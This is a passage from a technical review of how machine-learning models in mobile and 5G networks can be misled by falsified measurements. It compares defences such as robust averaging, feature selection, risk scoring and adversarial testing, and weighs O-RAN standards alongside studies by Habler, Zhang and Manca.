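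*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) showed that authenticating measurements only once in every interval of limited length keeps the estimation error bounded, even if the attacker avoids detection. A compromised phone can authenticate a false number, so a mobile operator would instead need an occasional independent measurement, for instance from its own test device.

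Several of the base station's counters qualify as trusted only in part:

| Value | What a hostile phone can do to it |
|---|---|
| Share of resource blocks in use | Change it with real traffic |
| Data delivered by the cell | Change it with real traffic |
| Number of connected devices | Add to it by connecting, but only by one |
| Number of retransmissions | Raise it by claiming that deliveries failed |
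| Average channel quality | Falsify its own contribution |

The first three counters remain accurate during such an attack, so a model that uses them to move other phones elsewhere is responding correctly, but they are misleading if a model uses them to predict what ordinary customers will need next week.

On the example network in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, the system could withstand two corrupt channels without trusted counters and six with three of them.

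### Removing features and keeping spares

An operator can also choose which features the model uses. Removing the features that an attacker could change protected the channel-quality model described earlier and reduced its accuracy only slightly. But removing features just because they are redundant makes a model less secure, because it then depends more on the remaining features.

Knapińska and Furdek (2025), in *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors*, measured this effect in models that detect attacks on optical fibres. They used data from a laboratory network in which experimenters inserted jamming signals into the fibre or disturbed the polarisation of the light. Each record had 31 features, such as received power and error rates. They then retrained each model on only the 10 to 12 features that influenced it most.

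The smaller models were faster. Decision time fell by up to 25% for a neural network and up to 64% for a support vector machine, and a model built from decision trees became twice as fast. Accuracy on undisturbed data rose slightly for models trained on all the attacks together.

The team then replaced each model's most influential feature, and related values such as its maximum and minimum, with random noise. The neural network trained on all the attacks together lost less than 2% of its detection quality with all 31 features, but about 7% with the reduced set. The difference was smaller on average. The table gives the loss in balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of attacks and the share of normal records that a model recognises correctly.

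| Model | Loss with all features | Loss after feature selection |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00% | 3.13% |
| Decision trees | 1.43% | 1.59% |
| Support vector machine | 8.70% | 12.54% |
| Average | 3.71% | 5.75% |

Knapińska and Furdek didn't test changes calculated by an attacker, which might do more harm than random noise. Spare features help only if the attacker can't change them too. Replacing the related values together was therefore a sensible test, because the average, maximum and minimum of one false measurement are all likely to be false.

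### What the defences cost

Robust averages lose some accuracy even when nobody attacks. For a large group of sensors with normally distributed noise, the median's typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's. A median can also hide accurate reports from a minority of devices. If 35 phones have a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 15 phones in a basement have −5 dB, the mean is 5.5 dB but the median is 10 dB. A model that receives only the median cannot detect the poor service in the basement.

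Rejecting unusual reports involves a similar choice. Suppose 50 phones report once a second, and their honest values follow a normal distribution. The fusion centre rejects every report that is too far from the expected value, and an attacker sends the largest accepted value from three phones:

| Limit, in standard deviations | Honest reports rejected per hour | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 490 | 0.18 standard deviations |
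| 2 | About 8,200 | 0.12 standard deviations |

The stricter limit reduces the attacker's influence by a third but rejects about 17 times as many honest reports. Rejections also become more likely when real conditions change, which is when the network most needs accurate information. Krentsel and colleagues warn that fixed checks can discard unusual but correct inputs during a disaster that affects many routers at once. The detectors for false KPIs and the influence limits on radio sensors also make some mistakes in normal operation.

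CrossCheck avoids most false alarms by setting its limits from a period when the operator believes the network is healthy. In the network tested, it accepted the traffic data if they matched the link measurements on more than 71.4% of links. This tolerance makes small errors harder to detect. Like MARRS, CrossCheck depends on the initial period being free of false data.

Secure state estimation takes a lot of computation. The method by Mishra and colleagues runs a separate estimator for every group of sensors that might be uncompromised. With 20 sensors, of which eight may be compromised, it needs 125,970 estimators. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that finds the state that minimizes the total discrepancy with the measurements instead of the number of false channels. For repeated measurements of one quantity, this method gives the median.

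The faster method can withstand fewer false reports if some channels react much more strongly than others. Suppose two sensors report a quantity directly and a third reports ten times its value. An error of 1 in the estimate adds 10 to the third sensor's discrepancy but only 2 to the other two combined. The method's estimate therefore always depends only on the third sensor's report, even if that sensor is compromised and the other two agree.

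These methods may also have to wait for more data. Exact recovery can require as many time steps as there are numbers in the state, so recovering a state of 100 numbers with one report a second could take up to 100 seconds. CrossCheck needs about 10 seconds for each check, which is acceptable for a controller that makes decisions every few minutes. Krentsel and colleagues suggest running the check while the controller calculates its next decision, to reduce the delay. An xApp has at most a second to act, so it would have to act before such a check finished.

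## How do researchers and standards bodies assess the threat?

Every defence reduces accuracy, takes time or costs money, so an operator has to decide which attacks are worth defending against. Security engineers usually estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. For false measurements, both estimates depend on what the attacker controls and knows, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

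### Scoring the risk to one model

Besides attacking the traffic-steering model, Habler and colleagues developed a method for assessing the risk to any learned model in an O-RAN network. They first list the assets to protect, from the raw data to the trained model and the application that acts on its output. The assessment itself has eight steps:

1. Describe the model and its task.
2. Choose one kind of attacker, and specify where in the network the model is trained and used.
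3. Rank the impact of seven threats, such as a wrong output, a stolen model or a slower response.
4. Score what the attacker can do and what she knows, from 0 to 1.
5. List what each attack technique requires and how effective it was in earlier research. This list is the same for every model.
6. Calculate the risk of each technique.
7. Sort the techniques by risk.
8. Choose defences that work against the worst ones and that the model can afford in accuracy, speed and memory.

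The method distinguishes six kinds of attacker: application developers, developers of the O-RAN platform, suppliers of container software, hardware suppliers, user devices, and outside providers of data or models. The developers and suppliers needn't be hostile, since someone else may tamper with their products before delivery.

The risk of a technique is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{risk} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood}$$

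The likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores for everything the technique requires. For a hostile phone that attacks traffic steering with the fast gradient sign method, the scores are:

| What the attack depends on | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How well the operator checks its data | Basic checks | 0.4 |
| How the features are computed | Extensive processing by experts | 0.5 |
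| Altering the live data | Easy | 0.8 |
| Access to the model | Publicly available | 1 |
| Sending the altered input | Possible remotely | 1 |
| Feedback from the model | Decisions only | 0.6 |
| Knowledge of the data used | Raw data | 0.8 |

The average is 5.1/7, or about 0.73. Habler and colleagues rate this technique's effectiveness at 1. They rate the impact at 6 if the model gives a wrong output for one chosen input and at 10 if it gives wrong outputs for every input. The table compares four techniques:

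| Technique | Effectiveness | Likelihood | Risk, one wrong output | Risk, all outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 1 | 0.79 | 4.74 | 7.90 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 1 | 0.73 | 4.37 | 7.29 |
| Evasion through a surrogate model | 0.8 | 0.66 | 3.15 | 5.26 |
| Evasion with HopSkipJump | 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 3.64 |

They suggest countering the poisoning attack at the top by cleaning the training data, removing noise or adding a detector. An earlier study they cite found that cleaning the data made a model 10% more robust but reduced its accuracy by 1% to 3% and made training five times longer.

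The ranking depends on the doubtful assumption that a phone's owner has full access to the model. Habler and colleagues assume this because O-RAN's software is open, but an operator can run open software and keep its trained parameters secret. Elsewhere in the paper, they assume that an attacker with a user device knows only the model's task and sees only its decisions.

Averaging the scores can also give an attack a high risk rating when the attacker lacks something essential to it. If the phone's owner had no access to the model, the access score would fall from 1 to 0 and the likelihood from 0.73 to 0.59. The maximum risk would still be 5.9, higher than the 5.3 for the surrogate attack, which doesn't need the model. Users of the method should therefore first rule out every technique for which the attacker lacks something essential. The team's spreadsheet does this in some cases, for instance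 by giving zero risk to attacks that need the model's confidence scores.

Habler and colleagues consider a cell's data much harder to falsify than a phone's, because the attacker must first break into the cell. The company in *Rogue Cell* already owns its cell, so it doesn't need to break in. An operator that shares sites with competitors should therefore count such a company as a potential attacker.

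### What the standards ask for

The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which writes the O-RAN specifications, has its own threat analysis. Its security update lists version 8.0 of the analysis, dated February 2026 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). An earlier edition, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025), rates severity and likelihood separately, combines them in a matrix and devotes a section to threats against AI systems. The analysis is advisory, and separate specifications contain the binding requirements.

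Those requirements protect measurements well in transit. On the E2 interface, IPsec encrypts the data, detects changes, confirms the sender and stops anyone from replaying old messages. A compromised base station can still send a false measurement through this protected connection.

The mandatory requirements for AI cover more than access, but none of their headings directly concerns the truth of a live measurement:

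| Question | Requirements listed by O-RAN ALLIANCE |
|---|---|
| Who may send data or use the model? | Authentication, authorisation and encryption |
| Is the training data sound? | Secure data sourcing, prevention of data poisoning |
| Can the model tolerate altered inputs? | Adversarial training, combinations of several models, robust models |
| Is a live measurement true? | None by name, though data sanitisation and input validation could help |

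Input validation can reject an impossible signal power, such as +500 dBm, but not a false value within the normal range.

When the Alliance polled operators in early 2025, their six security priorities included more basic concerns, such as encryption, certificates and product certification, but not AI. The Alliance now lists AI security among its preparations for 6G. The *Open RAN Security Report*, published by the Australian government, lists AI poisoning among its open challenges.

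Two other bodies have written more general standards. ITU's *Recommendation X.1821* (2026), approved in June, gives guidelines for analysing security risks to 5G network assets. ETSI, the European standards body that has also published O-RAN's security specifications, has a baseline security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223. A general AI standard can't specify which second measurement would expose a false signal report, so the operator has to work that out for each model.

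### How strong should the test attacker be?

Some researchers test models against an attacker who knows everything about them. Le and colleagues did this by giving their attackers a complete copy of the scheduler. A model that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a weaker one, so the operator doesn't have to guess what real attackers know and is prepared if an employee leaks the model.

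Other researchers, including Apruzzese and colleagues, object that such attackers rarely exist in 5G networks, so tests against them exaggerate the danger and may lead operators to adopt the wrong defence. Adversarial training, for example, almost tripled the forecasting error on clean data in the 2023 stress test.

The argument for all-knowing attackers is valid only if the strong attacker can make every change that the weak one can. Let $S_1$ be the set of changes available to the weak attacker, $S_2$ the set available to the strong one, and $J$ the damage. Then

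$$S_1 \subseteq S_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \in S_1} J(\boldsymbol{\delta}) \le \max_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \in S_2} J(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

Standard tests often break this condition by letting the attacker change every input value, but only slightly. In the earlier example with 50 phones that each report 10 dB, an attacker who controlled three phones raised the mean to 11.2 dB and the maximum to 30 dB. An all-knowing attacker who may change every report by up to 1 dB can raise both only to 11 dB. A model could therefore withstand the second attacker and still fail against the first.

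Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, found this problem in models that predict road traffic from roadside sensors. He tested a leading form of adversarial training, which prepares a model for small changes to its inputs, against false readings that imitate a real traffic jam. These readings could differ greatly from the true values, but they had to change smoothly over time and fit those of neighbouring sensors.

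The training reduced the error under attack in ten of the 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, and increased it in the other five. In two of the ten, the error fell by about half or more, so Zhang overstates the case in calling the training nearly useless against this attack. Training on the imitation traffic jams themselves reduced the error in all 15 combinations, though sometimes only slightly.

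However, Zhang also defends the use of all-knowing attackers, since a defence can look strong simply because the test attacker failed to find a change that works. When he tests his own detector, he therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, but limits which sensors she controls. This is more useful to an operator than either extreme, because it limits the attacker to equipment she could plausibly reach and doesn't rely on her ignorance of the system.

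| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing attacker | A harmful input exists within the allowed changes | This search found none, but another might |
| Attacker with realistic control and knowledge | Someone with that access could do the harm under the tested conditions | This attacker failed, but one with more knowledge might not |

Only a mathematical upper limit on the damage can turn a failed attack into a guarantee, and then only for the changes it covers.

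### Sensors observed, altered and harmed

Zhang distinguishes three groups of sensors: those the attacker can observe, those she can alter, and those whose forecasts she wants to damage. He assumes she can observe every sensor she can alter. The damaged forecasts may be for the altered sensors or only for their neighbours.

In a mobile network, it is also useful to separate what an attacker can see, what it can alter and who is harmed. A company that runs one cell can see and alter that cell's KPIs, but the harm may fall on phones in neighbouring cells. A study that reports only that "the attacker controls 5% of the network" leaves out what the attacker can see and who is harmed.

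In Zhang's main experiments, the attacker tries to spoil the forecasts for a stretch of road with five sensors by altering the readings from those sensors and their direct neighbours. In one case from the San Francisco Bay Area, the true speed was 68.1 miles per hour, and the false readings lowered the recorded speed from 68.7 to 58.6. The ordinary model then predicted a traffic jam with a speed of 31. A model trained on this attack predicted 53.9, which would still make the journey seem 26% longer than it was. Zhang's detector, which compares each sensor with its neighbours and its own recent readings, raised the forecast to 60.3.

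An average over the whole network can hide such local damage. If an attack raises the error at $m$ of $N$ sensors and changes nothing elsewhere, then

$$\text{rise in the average error} = \frac{m}{N} \times \text{rise at the attacked sensors}$$

An attack that made small changes to one model's inputs raised its error on the five Bay Area sensors from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour. This adds only about 0.06 miles per hour to the average error across the network's 325 sensors.

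A very strong attack is harder to hide. The imitation traffic jam raised the same model's error on those five sensors to 41.1, which by the same formula would add 0.6 to the average error across the whole network. If that average is normally also about 1.9, the attack would increase it by nearly a third.

Zhang also found that an attacker needs little knowledge to choose which sensors to attack. In three of four comparisons, picking the sensors with the most connections on the public road map did more damage than using a copy of the model to find the most influential ones. In the fourth, random selection did the most damage.

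His attack is less realistic in that it calculates false readings for one window of 12 measurements at a time, whereas a live attacker would face the overlapping windows that Miermont and colleagues described.

### How to build a realistic test

A realistic test changes the raw data and then recalculates the features, so that related values stay consistent. Suppose a phone sends ten packets totaling 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 per packet. If a test changes only the average, to 900, it creates a record that no phone could produce. If it instead adds 400 bytes to each packet, the total rises to 9,000 and the average to 900.

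The altered data must also obey the protocol and still do what the attacker wants. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for detectors of attacks inside the 5G core network. The attacks use the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP), through which one part of the core controls how another handles users' traffic. To cut off a user, the attacker sends a forged deletion message, which must have type number 54 and identify an active session. Changing either to avoid detection would stop the message from cutting off its target.

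They write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\mathbf{p}' \equiv \mathbf{p}} \big[D(F(\mathbf{p}')) - \tau\big]_+ \quad \text{such that} \quad F(\mathbf{p}')_i = F(\mathbf{p})_i \;\text{ for all } i \notin C$$

$\mathbf{p}$ is the original packet, and $\mathbf{p}' \equiv \mathbf{p}$ means that the altered packet is valid and still does the same harm. $F$ computes the features, $D$ gives an anomaly score, $\tau$ is the alarm threshold and $C$ is the set of features that the attacker can change. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero, so the attacker succeeds when the result is zero.

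Feedback is the hardest part to reproduce because recorded data do not change in response to the model's decisions. Testing it requires a real network or a simulator that carries out those decisions, like the one in *Rogue Cell*.

### Seven guidelines and a detector that failed

Manca and colleagues propose four guidelines for training a detector for the 5G core:

- Leave out addresses and port numbers, because they describe one installation instead of normal behaviour.
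- Choose features that suit the protocol under attack.
- Fill in missing values, turn text into numbers and check how rescaling affects the results.
- Train only on normal traffic, since future attacks are unknown.

Their three guidelines for evaluating a detector are to use realistic data in which attacks are rare, report results for each type of attack, and test the detector against someone who tries to evade it. They also warn against testing a detector on packets from sessions it saw in training, because this almost guarantees a good result.

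They then tested 12 detectors and four combinations of detectors on a public dataset with five PFCP attacks. They tried to disguise each malicious packet in two ways. One was a single random change to the features the attacker could control. The other was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the changes that lower the anomaly score, combines them and varies them at random. The table gives results for one of their two genetic algorithms:

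| Detector | F1 with undisguised attacks | Evaded by a random change | Evaded by the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature histograms | 0.978 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Feature histograms, rescaled features | 0.903 | 0% | 0% |
| Combination of five detectors | 0.998 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Combination of five detectors, rescaled features | 0.992 | 0% | 50% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.495 | 0% | 0% |

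The combined detector's near-perfect score did not show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. Principal component analysis, which looks for departures from the main patterns in the data, is hardly a solution either, because almost two thirds of its alarms were false, although nobody evaded it.

The contrast between 0% and 98.4% exaggerates the value of the genetic algorithm. The random method had one try per packet, while the genetic algorithm had up to 100 and received the anomaly score after each. A fair comparison would give both the same number of tries.

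The experiment also falls short of its own guidelines. Flood attacks, which overwhelm the core with messages, supplied 1,026 of the 1,085 malicious packets. A detector that caught all of these and nothing else would find 95% of the malicious packets but miss the other four types of attack. Manca and colleagues break down normal detection by type of attack, but report only overall evasion rates.

The combined detectors used a validation set to learn how much weight to give each member detector. The paper describes this set as free of malicious packets, but its table lists 1,085. The detectors therefore probably had examples of the attacks they later had to recognise.

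Manca and colleagues changed features under rules meant to keep the packets valid, but they have not yet turned the results back into working network traffic, which they plan to do. Their attacker must be able to send PFCP messages inside the core and see the detector's scores, which an ordinary phone user can't do. The study is therefore more useful as a guide to testing than as an estimate of what an attacker with a few phones could achieve.

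### Evidence from live systems

For a 2020 art project, Simon Weckert used 99 smartphones to create the fake traffic jam mentioned earlier in Google Maps, a live commercial service. The project showed that a group of ordinary devices can mislead a service that relies on their reports without anyone breaking into it, but it didn't test how a mobile operator's model would respond.

The outages at the cloud provider that Krentsel and colleagues studied are evidence of how much damage wrong inputs can do in a working network, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often an attacker will supply such inputs.

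Some of the weaknesses in the laboratory studies exist in real software. One of the five PFCP attacks uses a flaw listed as CVE-2025-29646 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A listing doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw in an operator's network.

### How to read a reported success rate

These questions help to judge what a percentage means:

- **What does the rate count?** Luo and colleagues' success ratio left out every round in which their attacker chose not to attack. One detector tested by Manca and colleagues missed almost half of the undisguised attacks, so its evasion rate of 0% apparently covers only attacks it had already detected.
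- **What was the result without an attack?** The 77.74% figure from Ergu and colleagues ignored the failures that occurred in normal operation.
- **How well does a simple attack do?** Random noise already did much of the harm in the scheduler experiment. Both attacks need the same number of devices and tries for a fair comparison.
- **How much of the input did the attacker control?** Eight sensors out of 20 are a very different threat from three phones out of 50. The share of the data matters too, because a busy device may supply far more records than a quiet one.
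- **What did the attacker know, and could she have learned it?** A copy of the model, the other devices' values and the model's scores are three separate advantages.
- **Could a real device produce the altered data?** A change to finished features may be impossible to achieve with a phone, a radio signal or a valid packet.
- **Who was harmed?** The average may hide damage to one cell. It can also fall because of the attacker's own records, as with the cloned phones, while other users notice nothing.
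- **Did the attacker know about the defence?** If not, the result may only show that the defence recognises one old attack.
- **Did the network respond?** Without handovers, new measurements and retraining, the test can't show whether the damage grows or fades.
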